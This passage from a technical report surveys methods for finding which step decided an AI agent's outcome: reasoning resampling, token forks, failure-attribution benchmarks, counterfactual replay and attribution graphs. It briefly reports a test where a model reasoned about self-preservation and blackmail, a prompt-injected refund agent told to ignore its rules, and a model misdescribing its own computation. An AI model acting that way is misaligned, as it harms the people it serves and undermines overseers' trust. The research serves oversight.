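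Heads with high kurtosis on half of the problems tended to have high kurtosis on the other half too (a correlation of 0.67). To test whether the model needs these receiver heads, the researchers switched off 512 of its 1,920 heads. Accuracy on 32 mathematics problems fell from 64 to 28 per cent when they switched off receiver heads, and to 37 per cent when they switched off other heads from the same layers. With 256 heads switched off, accuracy was 49 per cent for receiver heads and 53 per cent for the others. Receiver heads seem to matter somewhat more than other heads, but the model can still solve some problems without many of them.

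The receiver heads attended more to plans, expressions of uncertainty and self-checks than to other sentences. Their attention to self-checks conflicts with the resampling results, in which self-checks had fairly low importance. When a model attends to a check it has just made, it may well be confirming an answer that was already settled. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) applies the same attention scores to a smaller, seven-billion-parameter model, and many of the influential sentences it identifies are also plans or self-reflection. That supports the pattern in the attention scores, but it isn't evidence that these sentences change the outcome.

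The third measure of Bogdan and colleagues blocks all attention to one sentence, in every layer and head, and records how much the model's predictions for each later sentence change. Because the text stays fixed, this estimates the direct effect of one sentence on another, whereas resampling also includes effects that pass through the sentences in between. In the hexadecimal problem, the attention-blocking measure linked the early doubt about the 20-bit answer to the later sentence that pointed out the discrepancy. But blocking attention creates a situation that did not occur in the model's training, which may distort its predictions.

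To compare this measure with resampling, Bogdan and colleagues also used resampling to score pairs of sentences. Each score is the probability that the later sentence, or one very similar to it, appears when the earlier sentence stays, minus the probability that it appears when the model replaces the earlier sentence. In a problem about page numbers, a plan to count the fours in the units place raised the probability of a later sentence about starting with the fours by 0.39. The score is negative when the earlier sentence makes the later one less likely, as when a sentence that added up the fours lowered the probability of a later recheck by 0.22.

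The three measures agree only weakly. The table gives average rank correlations, which are 1 if two measures rank sentences or pairs of sentences in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated.

| Measures compared | Average correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Receiver heads and resampling | 0.22 | 0.17 to 0.30 |
| Receiver heads and suppression | 0.19 | 0.10 to 0.28 |
| Suppression and resampling, all pairs | 0.20 | 0.12 to 0.27 |
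| Suppression and resampling, fewer than five sentences apart | 0.34 | 0.27 to 0.40 |

Bogdan and colleagues consider the agreement between suppression and resampling substantial, given that the two capture partly different effects and resampling is noisy. The correlation was positive in 19 of the 20 texts, but correlations around 0.2 are far too low for an investigator to use one measure in place of the other when looking for the sentence that decided a refund. Attention scores take little compute, so an investigator can use them to choose which sentences to resample first.

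Another way to score pairs of sentences is to use log-probabilities. In *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) introduce AttriCoT, which deletes each sentence once, records how the log-probability of every later sentence changes, and fits a linear formula to the changes. Each deletion takes one forward pass, which covers all the later sentences, so the number of passes grows only in proportion to the number of sentences.

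Wei and colleagues compared AttriCoT with the suppression measure by deleting the highest-ranked sentences and recording how much less likely the target sentence became. AttriCoT did better in 19 of 20 combinations of model and dataset. On GSM8K, a set of mathematics word problems, it scored 3 to 19 per cent higher than the better version of the suppression measure. The test favours AttriCoT, though, because it measures the same quantity that AttriCoT estimates. Wei and colleagues call their method local because it explains one text. It can't show what the model would have written instead, so it doesn't replace resampling for finding decision points.

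### Forks at a single token

In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024), Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues looked for single tokens that change the outcome. They had GPT-3.5 write a response and, at each position, noted up to ten alternative tokens with a probability of at least 5 per cent. They continued the text 30 times from each alternative and used a second model to extract the final answers.

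Averaging the outcomes of the possible next tokens, weighted by their probabilities, gives the expected outcome before the model chooses one. Suppose C7 has reached "I will", and the next token is "refund" with probability 0.7 or "report" with probability 0.3. If 95 per cent of continuations after "refund" lead to a refund, and 10 per cent of those after "report" do, the expected refund rate is 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.695. Once the model writes "refund", the rate jumps to 0.95. Bigelow and colleagues calculate the expected outcome at every token and use a statistical model to find sudden changes in it.

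In one question, the model had to identify an actress by her date of birth. The correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most likely outcome until the model began to write "Mia Sara", and after that nearly every continuation ended in the wrong answer. Other forks were harder to anticipate. In an arithmetic problem, the final answer depended on whether the model wrote an opening bracket or the word "by".

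The researchers tested 30 questions for each of seven tasks. They found at least one sudden change in 63 per cent of responses to a puzzle about the last letters of names, and in 27 to 43 per cent of responses on mathematics and general questions. The figure was 7 per cent for short stories and zero for a simple coin-flip task. Most responses in six of the seven tasks had no detectable fork.

A second analysis counted all alternatives that would have changed the outcome, whether or not the model chose them. The average chance of completing a response without sampling any of these was only 13 to 33 per cent, depending on the task, because many small risks add up over a long text.

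These estimates may exaggerate how unstable the responses were. Bigelow and colleagues weight each continuation by its probability, although random sampling already produces likely continuations more often. With long texts, a few of the 30 continuations could have most of the weight, and chance differences between them could look like forks. GPT-3.5 is also an old model that wrote short reasoning, so it had less opportunity to notice and correct a mistake. For an agent that writes long reasoning, resampling whole sentences is more practical, and the investigator can then examine the tokens of any sentence that matters.

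### When the model restates what someone removed

*Thought Branches* uses a resilience score to measure how persistently a model returns to a removed idea. A program replaces a sentence, then searches the new continuation for the closest match to the original. If the match is similar enough, the program resamples from that point and searches again. The score is the number of rounds in which the idea reappears.

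In the blackmail test, statements about self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", disappeared after about one to four rounds, sooner than any other type of sentence. The researchers then recalculated importance using only rollouts in which the idea never returned:

importance⁺⁺(*S*ᵢ) = D_KL[ p(*A*′ | no later sentence resembles *S*ᵢ) ‖ p(*A*) ]

Plans stood out by this measure, while statements about self-preservation had an importance of only about 0.001 to 0.003 nats. The researchers call this a null result and do not claim it settles whether self-preservation influences the models.

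The high score for plans may partly follow from how the score is defined. A rollout that never mentions threatening the executive is unlikely to end in blackmail, whatever led the model to the idea. Likewise, if an investigator keeps only versions of C7 that never propose a refund, few will end in a refund. This would make "A refund would suit this customer" look decisive without explaining why the model proposed a refund. The corrected measure is more informative for ideas that differ from the action, such as the high ratings or the delay.

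The source of the replacement text also matters. In the blackmail test, the researchers inserted sentences that expressed doubt, ethical concerns or other reasons to pause. Handwritten sentences and sentences from other texts had effects close to zero on average. Sentences the model had produced at the same point had much larger effects, and for some targets they eliminated blackmail. The model ignored 24.5 per cent of the handwritten insertions and 11.4 per cent of its own.

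For mathematics problems, the order was reversed, and the model ignored 9.2 per cent of handwritten insertions and 32.3 per cent of its own. The model's own sentences are still the better default for a case like the refund, because the agent might really have written them.

### How many rollouts to use

The number of usable rollouts limits how small an effect an investigator can detect. The next table gives the approximate margin of error for an outcome that occurs half the time. It also gives the average divergence that chance would produce if the sentence had no effect, assuming two possible outcomes and 100 rollouts that keep the sentence.

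| Rollouts with a different sentence | 95% margin (percentage points) | Divergence from chance (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | ±31 | 0.055 |
| 30 | ±18 | 0.022 |
| 100 | ±10 | 0.010 |
| 400 | ±5 | 0.006 |

The first column counts only the rollouts that pass the similarity filter. If 95 of 100 replacements repeat the original idea, only five rollouts remain, and the estimate is nearly worthless. Bogdan and colleagues warn of high variance when fewer than about ten remain. The problem is worst for calculations, because the model tends to write the same one again. Testing many sentences also produces false positives. At a 5 per cent error rate, about seven of 144 sentences would appear to matter by chance, so an investigator should confirm the highest-ranked ones with new rollouts.

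Resampling takes a lot of computation. If each rollout generates half of a 4,200-token response on average, running 100 rollouts at each of 144 positions generates about 30 million tokens. Deleting each sentence once, as AttriCoT does, requires processing about 0.6 million tokens. Bigelow and colleagues resampled much shorter texts, using about a million tokens per response at a cost of about two dollars.

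To save compute, one can resample every tenth sentence and then look more closely wherever the outcome changes, though this can miss a rise and a fall that cancel out between two checks. If many runs of the same task are available, another option is to resample only once from each sentence and average over groups of similar sentences. *Thought Branches* did this in its résumé experiment, using 500 reasoning texts for each version of a résumé. This method shows which ideas usually matter, but not which sentence decided a particular case.

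*Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026), a paper on software agents, resamples at most four actions per run, favouring those that change files and those the model was uncertain about. Uncertainty is only a rough guide to which actions matter, because a model can be uncertain between two wordings that lead to the same result, or confident in a choice that determines the outcome.

In the refund run, each rollout can stop as soon as the model names the tool it will call, so no tool has to run. If the outcome depends on what happens after the call, the investigator also has to restore the agent's environment, as *Agents' Last Doubt* (2026) did at 1,036 decision points. Sentence-level resampling also requires a model that can continue from partly written reasoning. An outside auditor who receives only a summary of the reasoning, as with Codex, can't restart the reasoning from a sentence in the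 middle.

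## Finding the step that decided the outcome of a run

An agent's action is often settled before the step that carries it out. *Causal Agent Replay* describes a support agent that reads a message telling it to ignore its rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides on the refund, and in the next step calls the refund tool, which moves the money. It then writes a polite confirmation. In the run about the late parcel, the refund call C8 likewise carries out a decision settled by the thought C7 or by something before it.

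### Asking a language model for the faulty step

The easiest way to find the step that decided a run's outcome is to show a language model the record and ask it. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested this on Who&When, a collection of 184 failures by teams of agents. For each failure, experts marked the decisive error, meaning the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed. The best methods at the time identified the right agent in 53.5 per cent of cases but the right step in only 14.2 per cent.

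Newer models seem hardly better when simply given the whole run. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested three recent models this way, and they found the exact step in 14.7 to 17.9 per cent of cases. The paper's own method reached 52.7 per cent. It has the model record which earlier results each step used, mark suspicious steps, and trace each error's source and effects. In one run, an agent retrieved a correct table of films, another agent misread it, and a later step gave a wrong count. The method correctly traced the wrong count to the misreading.

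The gap between the two approaches is much smaller if near misses count. The table shows percentage accuracy for GLM-5.2, which gave the method its best results.

| Answer counts as correct if it is | Whole run shown at once | DeFA |
|---|---|---|
| The exact step | 17.9 | 52.7 |
| Within one step | 46.7 | 57.1 |
| Within three steps | 68.5 | 71.7 |

More than a quarter of the plain answers were off by exactly one step, so an investigator who reads the neighbouring steps anyway would gain only about ten points from the more elaborate method. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) also claim the best step accuracy on each of the benchmark's two parts separately, in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, so it isn't clear which method is ahead.

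All these figures measure agreement with experts who judged the runs by reading them. Nobody corrected the marked step and ran the agents again, and each of the three experts was unsure about 15 to 30 per cent of their labels. According to *ReCast* (2026), a later benchmark called Who&When Pro was built by inserting errors into successful runs and keeping only the runs that then failed, so the step that caused each failure is known. On 300 of these runs, Deng and colleagues found the exact step in 80.3 per cent of cases, again with GLM-5.2.

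Inserted errors can be easy to recognise, however. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) trained a simple classifier that reads each step's reasoning in isolation. It found the error in 95 to 100 per cent of runs from two of the benchmark's agent systems. In one of these systems, the written reasoning almost always stopped at the inserted error. Models that Xu and Gao fine-tuned on that system's labels scored close to 100 per cent, but lost 31 to 99 points when the researchers added ordinary reasoning after the error.

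On another benchmark, which mixes inserted and natural failures, a similar classifier was right for 65.7 per cent of the inserted errors and 20.0 per cent of the natural ones. GPT-4.1 did slightly better on the natural errors than on the inserted ones (54.5 per cent against 48.1). The 80.3 per cent is therefore weak evidence about failures that agents produce on their own. A method can also do well by always guessing the last step if the error is usually there. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) recommends reporting how far a method beats the best fixed guess.

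The deciding step is harder to find in longer runs. In *AgentHallu* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 located the source of a false answer in 40.3 per cent of runs with up to five steps and in 23.9 per cent of runs with eleven or more. The benchmark excludes runs on which GPT-5 and three other models all agreed, so these rates probably understate how well models do on typical runs.

### Drawing a step again and running the agent forward

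Instead of judging the record, an investigator can change the run and see what happens. The program in *Causal Agent Replay* restores the agent to its exact state before a chosen step, makes one change, and lets the agent continue. It offers five kinds of change, which would look like this in the refund run:

- **Resampling an action:** the model writes C7 again from the same context.
- **Forcing an action:** a status report takes the place of the refund call C8.
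- **Replacing an observation:** the lookup result C5 becomes "arriving today".
- **Editing the context:** the memory C6 disappears before the model writes C7.
- **Changing the policy:** a different model takes over from C7 onwards.

Attribution uses the first of these because it changes only the random draw. The program resamples each of the agent's steps in this way and compares the rate of bad outcomes in the new runs with the original outcome. The numbers in the table are invented to match the earlier refund rate of 58 per cent from the start of C7.

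| Step drawn again | Refunds in 100 new runs | Difference from the original run (points) |
|---|---|---|
| C3, thought: look up the order | 57 | −43 |
| C4, order lookup | 59 | −41 |
| C7, thought in favour of a refund | 58 | −42 |
| C8, refund | 100 | 0 |

C3 and C4 appear to matter as much as C7, although neither involved a refund. When the model rewrites C3, it also rewrites C7, and the new C7 often leads to a different outcome. An early step can therefore have a large effect just because rewriting it means a later step is rewritten too.

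Shah's point-of-commitment rule deals with this by selecting the latest step whose effect has a confidence interval that excludes zero, which is the last point at which a new decision could still change the outcome. Here that step is C7. The memory C6 isn't in the table because the agent did not generate it. If deleting C6 before resampling C7 cut refunds from 58 per cent to 10, that would mean the memory made the refund likely, even though C7 was still the point of commitment.

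Shah tested the rule on an artificial three-step process in which the middle step decides the outcome. The rule correctly identified the middle step, and resampling the last step had no significant effect. This test is a useful check that the program works, but the answer is less clear in a run where many steps each shift the outcome a little.

### Failures that need two steps

Single-step effects are misleading when a failure requires two mistakes. Suppose the refund breaks company policy only if the agent misreads both the policy and the delivery date. Correcting either mistake while leaving the other in place prevents the failure, so each mistake looks fully responsible. But if the investigator resamples the other step and it usually comes out right, correcting the first rarely changes the outcome, and each mistake looks unimportant.

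Shah resolves this with Shapley values, which average a step's contribution over both situations, as they did for the two duplicate notes in the context. The players are now steps, and the value *v* of a set of steps is the rate of bad outcomes when those steps keep their original actions and the agent resamples the rest.

In Shah's test, the outcome is bad only if two particular steps both go wrong. A step drawn again goes wrong with probability 0.3, which gives these values:

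*v*(neither kept) = 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09

*v*(one kept) = 0.3

*v*(both kept) = 1

Each step raises the rate by 0.21 if it comes first and by 0.70 if it comes second, so its exact Shapley value is (0.21 + 0.70) / 2 = 0.455. The program's estimates were 0.44 and 0.45 for these two steps and close to zero for a third step that had no influence. The three estimates add up to 0.909, and the exact total is 1 − 0.09 = 0.91. Resampling one step at a time would give effects of 0.91 for the first step and 0.70 for the second, which together far exceed the total.

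This accuracy requires a lot of computation, because every set of steps needs its own batch of runs. Shah's program therefore samples random orders of the steps within a fixed budget, and reruns any set that comes up again. Reusing the earlier estimate would save time but make the results look more certain than they are.

### Replacing a step with a correct one

Resampling an action shows what the same agent might have done instead, but for debugging it may be more useful to know whether a better action would have made the run succeed. *AgenTracer* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests this by going through a failed run from the beginning. At each step, a second model, given the correct solution, writes a corrected action, and the agents continue from there. The decisive error is the first step whose correction leads to success. This definition comes from Who&When, but *AgenTracer* applies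 it by rerunning the agents instead of relying on experts' judgement.

The two approaches can give different results for C7. Replacing C7 with the corrected thought that the policy doesn't allow a refund would prevent the refund almost every time. But if the agent argues for a refund in 99 of 100 new draws, resampling would show almost no effect for C7. A developer could still fix the agent by changing what happens at C7.

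Correcting steps in order also tends to put the blame on early ones. The algorithm of Zhang, Wang and colleagues stops searching after a single successful rerun. If the refund counts as the failure, drawing C3 again without a correction avoids it 43 per cent of the time. Even if the corrections did nothing useful, the search would then have about a two-thirds chance of stopping at C3 or C4, before it reached C7. Rerunning each correction several times and comparing the results with uncorrected reruns would reduce this problem. A correction may also give away part of the solution, although the second model is supposed to avoid that.

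The researchers used these labels, and runs in which they had inserted errors, to train a model with eight billion parameters to find the decisive step by reading the run. Without access to the correct answers, it was right in 20.7 and 37.3 per cent of cases on the two parts of Who&When, roughly matching Claude Sonnet 4, which scored 19.0 and 38.8 per cent.

### Reusing the original randomness

The difficulty with C3 came from the fresh random draws at later steps. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) removes them by reusing the random numbers from the original run, a simulation technique called common random numbers. A later step then changes only if the altered step affects it.

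Mahale compares the two versions on an invented chain of four steps, in which each action is either 0 or 1:

- Step 0 is a coin flip that affects nothing.
- Step 1 is a retrieval, also decided by a coin flip.
- Step 2 is another coin flip that affects nothing.
- Step 3 is a tool call that copies the retrieval's value with probability 0.9 and reverses it otherwise.

The outcome depends equally on the retrieval and the tool call:

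*y* = 0.5 *a*₁ + 0.5 *a*₃

In the original run, the actions were 0, 1, 1 and 1, so *y* = 1. Step 3 copied the retrieval because its random number, 0.77, was below 0.9.

With fresh randomness, redrawing step 0 also redraws every later step. The retrieval and the tool call then average 0.5 each, so *y* averages 0.5 and the score is 0.5 − 1 = −0.50. Redrawing the retrieval gives the same result. Redrawing step 2 leaves the retrieval at 1, and the new tool call is 1 with probability 0.9. The average outcome is then 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95, so the score is 0.95 − 1 = −0.05. Step 3 gets the same score.

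With the original random numbers, changing step 0 or step 2 changes nothing else, so both score exactly zero. A new retrieval returns 0 half the time, and the tool call copies the retrieved value because the tool call's random number is still 0.77. The outcome is therefore equally likely to be 0 or 1, which gives the retrieval a score of −0.50.

| Step | Role | Fresh randomness | Original randomness |
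|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No influence | −0.50 | 0 |
| 1 | Decisive retrieval | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| 2 | No influence | −0.05 | 0 |
| 3 | Tool call | −0.05 | −0.05 |

Mahale proves that, with fresh randomness, step 0 and the retrieval have equal scores on every possible run of this chain. No threshold could separate them, which supports Shah's decision to add a rule that doesn't rely on the size of the effect.

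But the point-of-commitment rule doesn't select the retrieval either. It selected the tool call in all 60 runs of the chain that Mahale generated, because the tool call is the last step with any effect. In 52 runs, the retrieval had the largest effect under the original randomness, so the two methods disagreed on those runs.

Mahale considers both answers defensible. The point of commitment shows where the outcome became inevitable, and the other method shows which step's own action changed the outcome. A company that wants to stop unwarranted refunds could put a check at the point of commitment. To learn what led its agent toward issuing one, it would have to examine earlier steps.

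The point of commitment also depends on how many new runs the investigator uses. The tool call has an effect of −0.05 because one new draw in ten reverses the retrieval. With 20 new runs, the confidence interval would usually include zero, and the rule would often select the retrieval instead. With 100, it would almost always select the tool call.

### When a score of zero is misleading

On about one run in ten, the decisive retrieval scores exactly zero under both methods. This happens when step 3 draws a random number of 0.9 or more and reverses the retrieval. The outcome is then

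*y* = 0.5 *a*₁ + 0.5 (1 − *a*₁) = 0.5

whatever the retrieval returns. Its direct contribution and its effect through the tool call cancel exactly, so more runs wouldn't reveal either of them. Yet if the tool call stays at its original value, drawing the retrieval again shifts the average outcome by 0.25. These cancellations probably also explain the eight runs on which the two methods agreed, because the tool call is then the only step left with an effect.

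The cancellation is exact only because the two routes have equal weight. When Mahale tried other weights, the zeros disappeared, but the problem can persist in a weaker form. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the retrieval's effect on these runs would be 0.1 instead of the usual 0.5, and an investigator might dismiss it as minor.

A step can also score zero because the agent has no alternative action. If the tool call always copied the retrieval, for example, resampling it would never change the action. All 100 new draws of the refund call C8 likewise issued the refund. Mahale therefore recommends reporting how often a new draw produced a different action. If none did, the zero means only that resampling could not test the step.

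### Direct and mediated effects

A retrieval can affect a decision directly and also by changing what the agent does later. To measure the direct effect, Mahale draws a step again and holds all later actions at their original values. The mediated effect is what remains:

mediated effect = total effect with the original randomness − direct effect

Holding the tool call at 1 in the original run of the chain gives outcomes of 0.5 and 1 for the two possible retrievals. These average 0.75, so the direct effect is −0.25. The total effect is −0.50, so the mediated effect is the remaining −0.25.

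The distinction adds little in the refund run if the outcome is only whether the customer received a refund. Holding C8 fixed also fixes that outcome, so every earlier step has a direct effect of zero. The distinction matters more in a case such as a credit decision, where a retrieved income figure might enter the final score and also trigger a later check.

Holding later actions fixed can produce situations that would rarely occur. When the new retrieval is 0, the tool call would return 1 only one time in ten, but the calculation sets it to 1 every time. A similar case would be a language agent issuing a refund right after writing that the policy forbids one. Mahale recommends reporting how plausible the fixed actions are in the cases where the step changed. If they are implausible, only a range for the mediated effect is justified.

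The two effects can also have opposite signs, for example when a retrieval supports approval but causes a later check to raise a flag. Mahale gives a version of the chain with *y* = 0.2 *a*₁ − 0.8 *a*₃. In the original run, the retrieval's direct effect is −0.10 and its mediated effect is +0.40, for a total of +0.30. Dividing the mediated effect by the total gives a "share" of 133 per cent. Ranking steps by this share would put the retrieval above a step that works entirely through later ones, so investigators should report both effects with their signs.

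These calculations are exact because Mahale designed the chain and knows how every step works. Shah's tests also used artificial processes with known causes. Mahale has published a plan for comparing the causal scores with ordinary monitoring data on a live system but has not run the experiment. We therefore don't know how often either method finds the right step in a real agent's run.

### Keeping two versions of a run comparable

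Reusing random numbers is harder with a language model than in a four-step chain. To choose a token, the software can lay the probabilities end to end on a line from 0 to 1, draw a random number, and take the token whose interval contains it. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 in the original run and 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 after a change. The same random number selects the same token in only 80 per cent of cases, because lowering the first token's probability moves the boundaries of the others.

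An alternative called maximal coupling pairs the two draws so that they agree as often as possible, which here is 90 per cent of the time. Its advantage over shared random numbers grows with the number of possible tokens. In Mahale's simulations, maximal coupling kept 82 per cent agreement for a moderate change in the probabilities. Shared random numbers gave up to 63 per cent with 32 tokens but as little as 0.4 per cent with 100,000, which is closer to the vocabulary of a real model. These results are for single draws from artificial distributions. In a real run, the texts would drift further apart with every mismatch.

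*Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) gives a simpler rule for small reinforcement-learning problems. The rule reuses the recorded action as long as the state matches the original run and draws a new one once the state differs. This distinguishes skill from luck. In one of the paper's examples, the reward depends on the last action on one path and on a coin flip on the other. The method correctly gives no credit to the last action on the coin-flip path.

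However, a language agent's state includes all its text, so even a reworded C3 would count as a different state. The agent would then resample every later step, and steps with no influence would again appear to matter.

Turning off randomness doesn't solve the problem either. At a temperature of zero, a model always takes the most likely token, so the same prompt should give the same text. Mahale cites an experiment by Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab in which 1,000 completions of one prompt at this setting contained 80 different texts, which first differed at the 103rd token. They differed because servers process requests in batches, and the load on the server slightly changed the results of the calculations. With software that gives the same results for any batch, all 1,000 completions were identical.

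An investigator should first replay the run unchanged and measure how often the agent takes the same actions again. Mahale's rule is to report no effect smaller than the variation in this replay. Shah found that a local model replays exactly if it handles one request at a time with a fixed random seed, but a company that uses a hosted model may not have this option.

### What to record

The saved conversation is seldom enough for a replay. The table summarises the main records that Mahale's methods need.

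| What to record | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| The order of the steps and the exact context for each one | The investigator can't restore the agent to the moment before a step |
| All tool results and retrieved memories, with the time of each reading | The replay may use different facts from the original run |
| A key for each random draw that depends only on the run, the step and the repetition | Later steps use fresh randomness, so a step with no influence can look decisive |
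| The model's probabilities at each draw | Maximal coupling is impossible, and estimates become less precise |
| The versions of the model, software and hardware | A software update can look like an effect of the altered step |
| A fixed rule for scoring the outcome, with no language model involved | The judge's own variation mixes with the effect |

Saving the probabilities takes the most resources. The key for the random draws requires no extra resources if developers plan for it, but nobody can add it after the run. The exact context also matters for agents that compact long conversations, as Codex does, because the full conversation doesn't show what text the model received at later steps.

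New runs are also a problem when the agent's tools act on the outside world. If the refund tool stayed connected, a hundred new runs from C7 would issue about 58 real refunds. Shah used only simulated tools. *AgentCheck* (2026) describes a layer between an agent and its tools that records every call and can change the response before the agent receives it. Such a layer could return the saved result for the order lookup and a fake confirmation for the refund, without issuing it.

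Saved results are no longer enough once the agent does something new. If a new version of C7 leads it to check the customer's earlier complaints, the record has no result for that check, and the investigator has to query the live system or invent one. Liu and Li (2026), in *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories*, consider replay the strongest kind of evidence they survey. But they note that hidden state, irreversible operations and changing services require snapshots of the environment as well as the text.

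Mahale proposes that developers label each tool as safe or unsafe to call again. A replay should block calls to unsafe tools and record each blocked call. Otherwise the estimate would leave out every run that reached such a tool, and those may be the runs in which the agent did the most harm.

### Explanation and record-keeping under the EU AI Act

Mahale reads the EU's AI Act to mean that people may have a right to an explanation of a decision before anyone has a duty to keep the records behind it. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk AI systems, and it has applied since 2 August 2026. The rules on logging in Article 12 and on technical documentation were due to apply from the same date to systems such as credit scoring, but an amendment of July 2026, Regulation 2026/1744, postponed them to 2 December 2027.

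The right's practical effect during these 16 months is debatable. The same amendment postponed the act's rules for classifying systems as high-risk, so a company might argue that the right depends on rules that don't yet apply. An agent that handles refunds for late parcels probably wouldn't count as high-risk anyway.

Article 86 doesn't require a company to identify the deciding step either, as Mahale acknowledges. It covers the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The duty falls on the organisation that uses the system, not the developer, who usually knows more about how the agent works. Developers must already investigate serious incidents under Article 73, but that article doesn't specify what records they should use.

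The logging rules may not close the gap when they take effect. Mahale finds that they set minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, not for credit scoring. A European standard on logging, which was open for comment until August 2026, could add more detail, but the draft isn't public. Companies must keep technical documentation for ten years but logs for at least six months. Someone who challenges a credit refusal after a year might therefore find a description of the agent but no record of the run that led to the refusal.

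## Looking inside the model at a single step

Resampling can show that the thought C7 committed the agent to a refund, and deleting the memory C6 can show that the memory made the refund likely. Neither method shows how the model used the memory. The model may have connected refunds with high ratings, or it may only have repeated the word "refund". An attribution graph traces the computation that produced one token, so it can sometimes distinguish between such possibilities.

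Researchers at the AI company Anthropic published the method in March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) explains how to build the graphs. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies them to Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's lightweight model at the time.

### How to build an attribution graph

Besides its attention heads, each layer of a language model has a block of artificial neurons called an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which transforms the information held at each token. Single neurons are hard to interpret because most of them respond to several unrelated things. The method therefore replaces them with units that are easier to label:

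1. Train a second network, called a transcoder, to reproduce the MLPs' outputs from their inputs. It has millions of units, called features, but the training penalises activity, so only a small number are active at any token.
2. Run the model on a prompt with the transcoder in place of the MLPs. Keep the attention pattern, meaning the weights of all the attention heads, exactly as it was in the original model. Wherever the transcoder's output differs from the MLP's, add an error term that makes up the difference.
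3. Choose one output token. Calculate how much each active feature, input token and error term contributed to every later feature and to the output.
4. Prune the graph by removing features and links with little influence on the output.
5. Label the remaining features by reading texts on which they are active, and group those that play a similar role.
6. Change the features in the original model and check whether its output responds as the graph predicts.

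Anthropic's transcoders are cross-layer, which means that a feature reads the model's state at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If *x*ₗ is the state at layer *l*, the feature activations *a*ₗ and the reconstructed MLP output *ŷ*ₗ are

*a*ₗ = JumpReLU(*E*ₗ *x*ₗ)

*ŷ*ₗ = *D*₁ₗ *a*₁ + *D*₂ₗ *a*₂ + … + *D*ₗₗ *a*ₗ

The tables of numbers *E* and *D* are what the transcoder learns, and JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero.

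Fixing the attention pattern makes the contributions in step 3 additive. The link from a source *s* to a later feature *t* has the strength

*A*(*s* → *t*) = *a*ₛ × *w*(*s* → *t*)

where *a*ₛ is the source's activation and *w* is the combined weight of all direct routes between the two. The strengths of all links into a feature add up to its total input. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a feature promoting the word "refund" receives 2.0 × 0.9 = 1.8 from a feature for high ratings, 3.0 × 0.2 = 0.6 from one for late deliveries, and 0.6 from error terms. Its total input is 3.0. Ratings account for 60 per cent of that, and a fifth remains unexplained.

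To decide what to prune, the program adds up each feature's influence along all paths to the output. This is the series that VTRACE uses for text, with γ = 1 and each feature's incoming links scaled to add up to 1. In one example, where the model completes an acronym, the default setting kept 55 nodes and a more cautious one kept 236. The completeness score is roughly the share of the important features' input that the graph accounts for. It was 0.70 for the small graph and 0.87 for the large one, so a graph small enough to fit on a page leaves out part of the explanation.

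### Dallas, Texas, Austin

After the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Haiku continues with "Austin". It could have worked out that Dallas is in Texas, or memorised a connection between the two cities. Lindsey and colleagues found both routes in the graph. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and features for the word "capital" activated features that promote the names of capitals. Together these activated features that promote "Austin". The graph also had direct links from Dallas to Austin.

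To test the longer route, the researchers suppressed the Dallas features in the original model. The Texas features became less active, the features promoting capitals hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features promoting capitals instead, the model's answers were no longer capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

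An attribution map over the prompt could not have shown the step through Texas, because the word "Texas" isn't in the prompt. An agent's reasons may also be missing from its text. If the refund depended on an unstated inference that the customer was about to complain, a map of C1 to C7 would divide the attribution among the words that led to that inference.

The model's answers, "Sacramento" and the other capitals, are stronger evidence than the changes in its features. The researchers' technique holds the model's activity at its altered values up to a chosen layer, so the direct effects on features before that layer must match the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output.

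### How the model adds 36 and 59

For the prompt "calc: 36+59=", the graph contains parallel paths. One uses the numbers' rough sizes to estimate a sum near 92. Another uses only the last digits and has features for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, which gives a number ending in 5. Combining these results gives 95.

Ameisen and colleagues tested this by suppressing the features for the final 6. The path for the last digit collapsed, the path for the rough size stayed mostly intact, and the model confidently answered 98, as expected if it had added 9 to itself in the last place. But suppressing the features for the final 9 gave 91, whereas adding 6 to itself in the last place would give 92, so this explanation is incomplete.

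When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it got its answer, it described the method taught in schools: add the ones, carry the 1, then add the tens. They traced the "95" in that conversation too and found the same features as before, so the model's description did not match the method they had traced.

Addition also gave the researchers a rare chance to check their labels, because they could run all 10,000 problems with numbers from 0 to 99 and see exactly when each feature was active. This revealed many mistakes in labels they had based only on example texts. For example, they had labeled a feature for adding 6 and 9 as representing any sum ending in 5. Nobody can list every possible refund request, so a label such as "wants high ratings" would be much less certain.

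### How much the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter, and even in those cases they say they captured only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved.

The transcoders are one source of error. The largest one for Haiku had 30 million features and a reconstruction error of 21.7 per cent, compared with 11.5 per cent for a smaller 18-layer model. When the transcoder fully replaced the smaller model's MLPs, without error terms, the resulting model's most likely next token matched the original's on half of the test prompts. The test used only prompts that the original model got right with less than 80 per cent confidence, so agreement on ordinary text would probably be higher.

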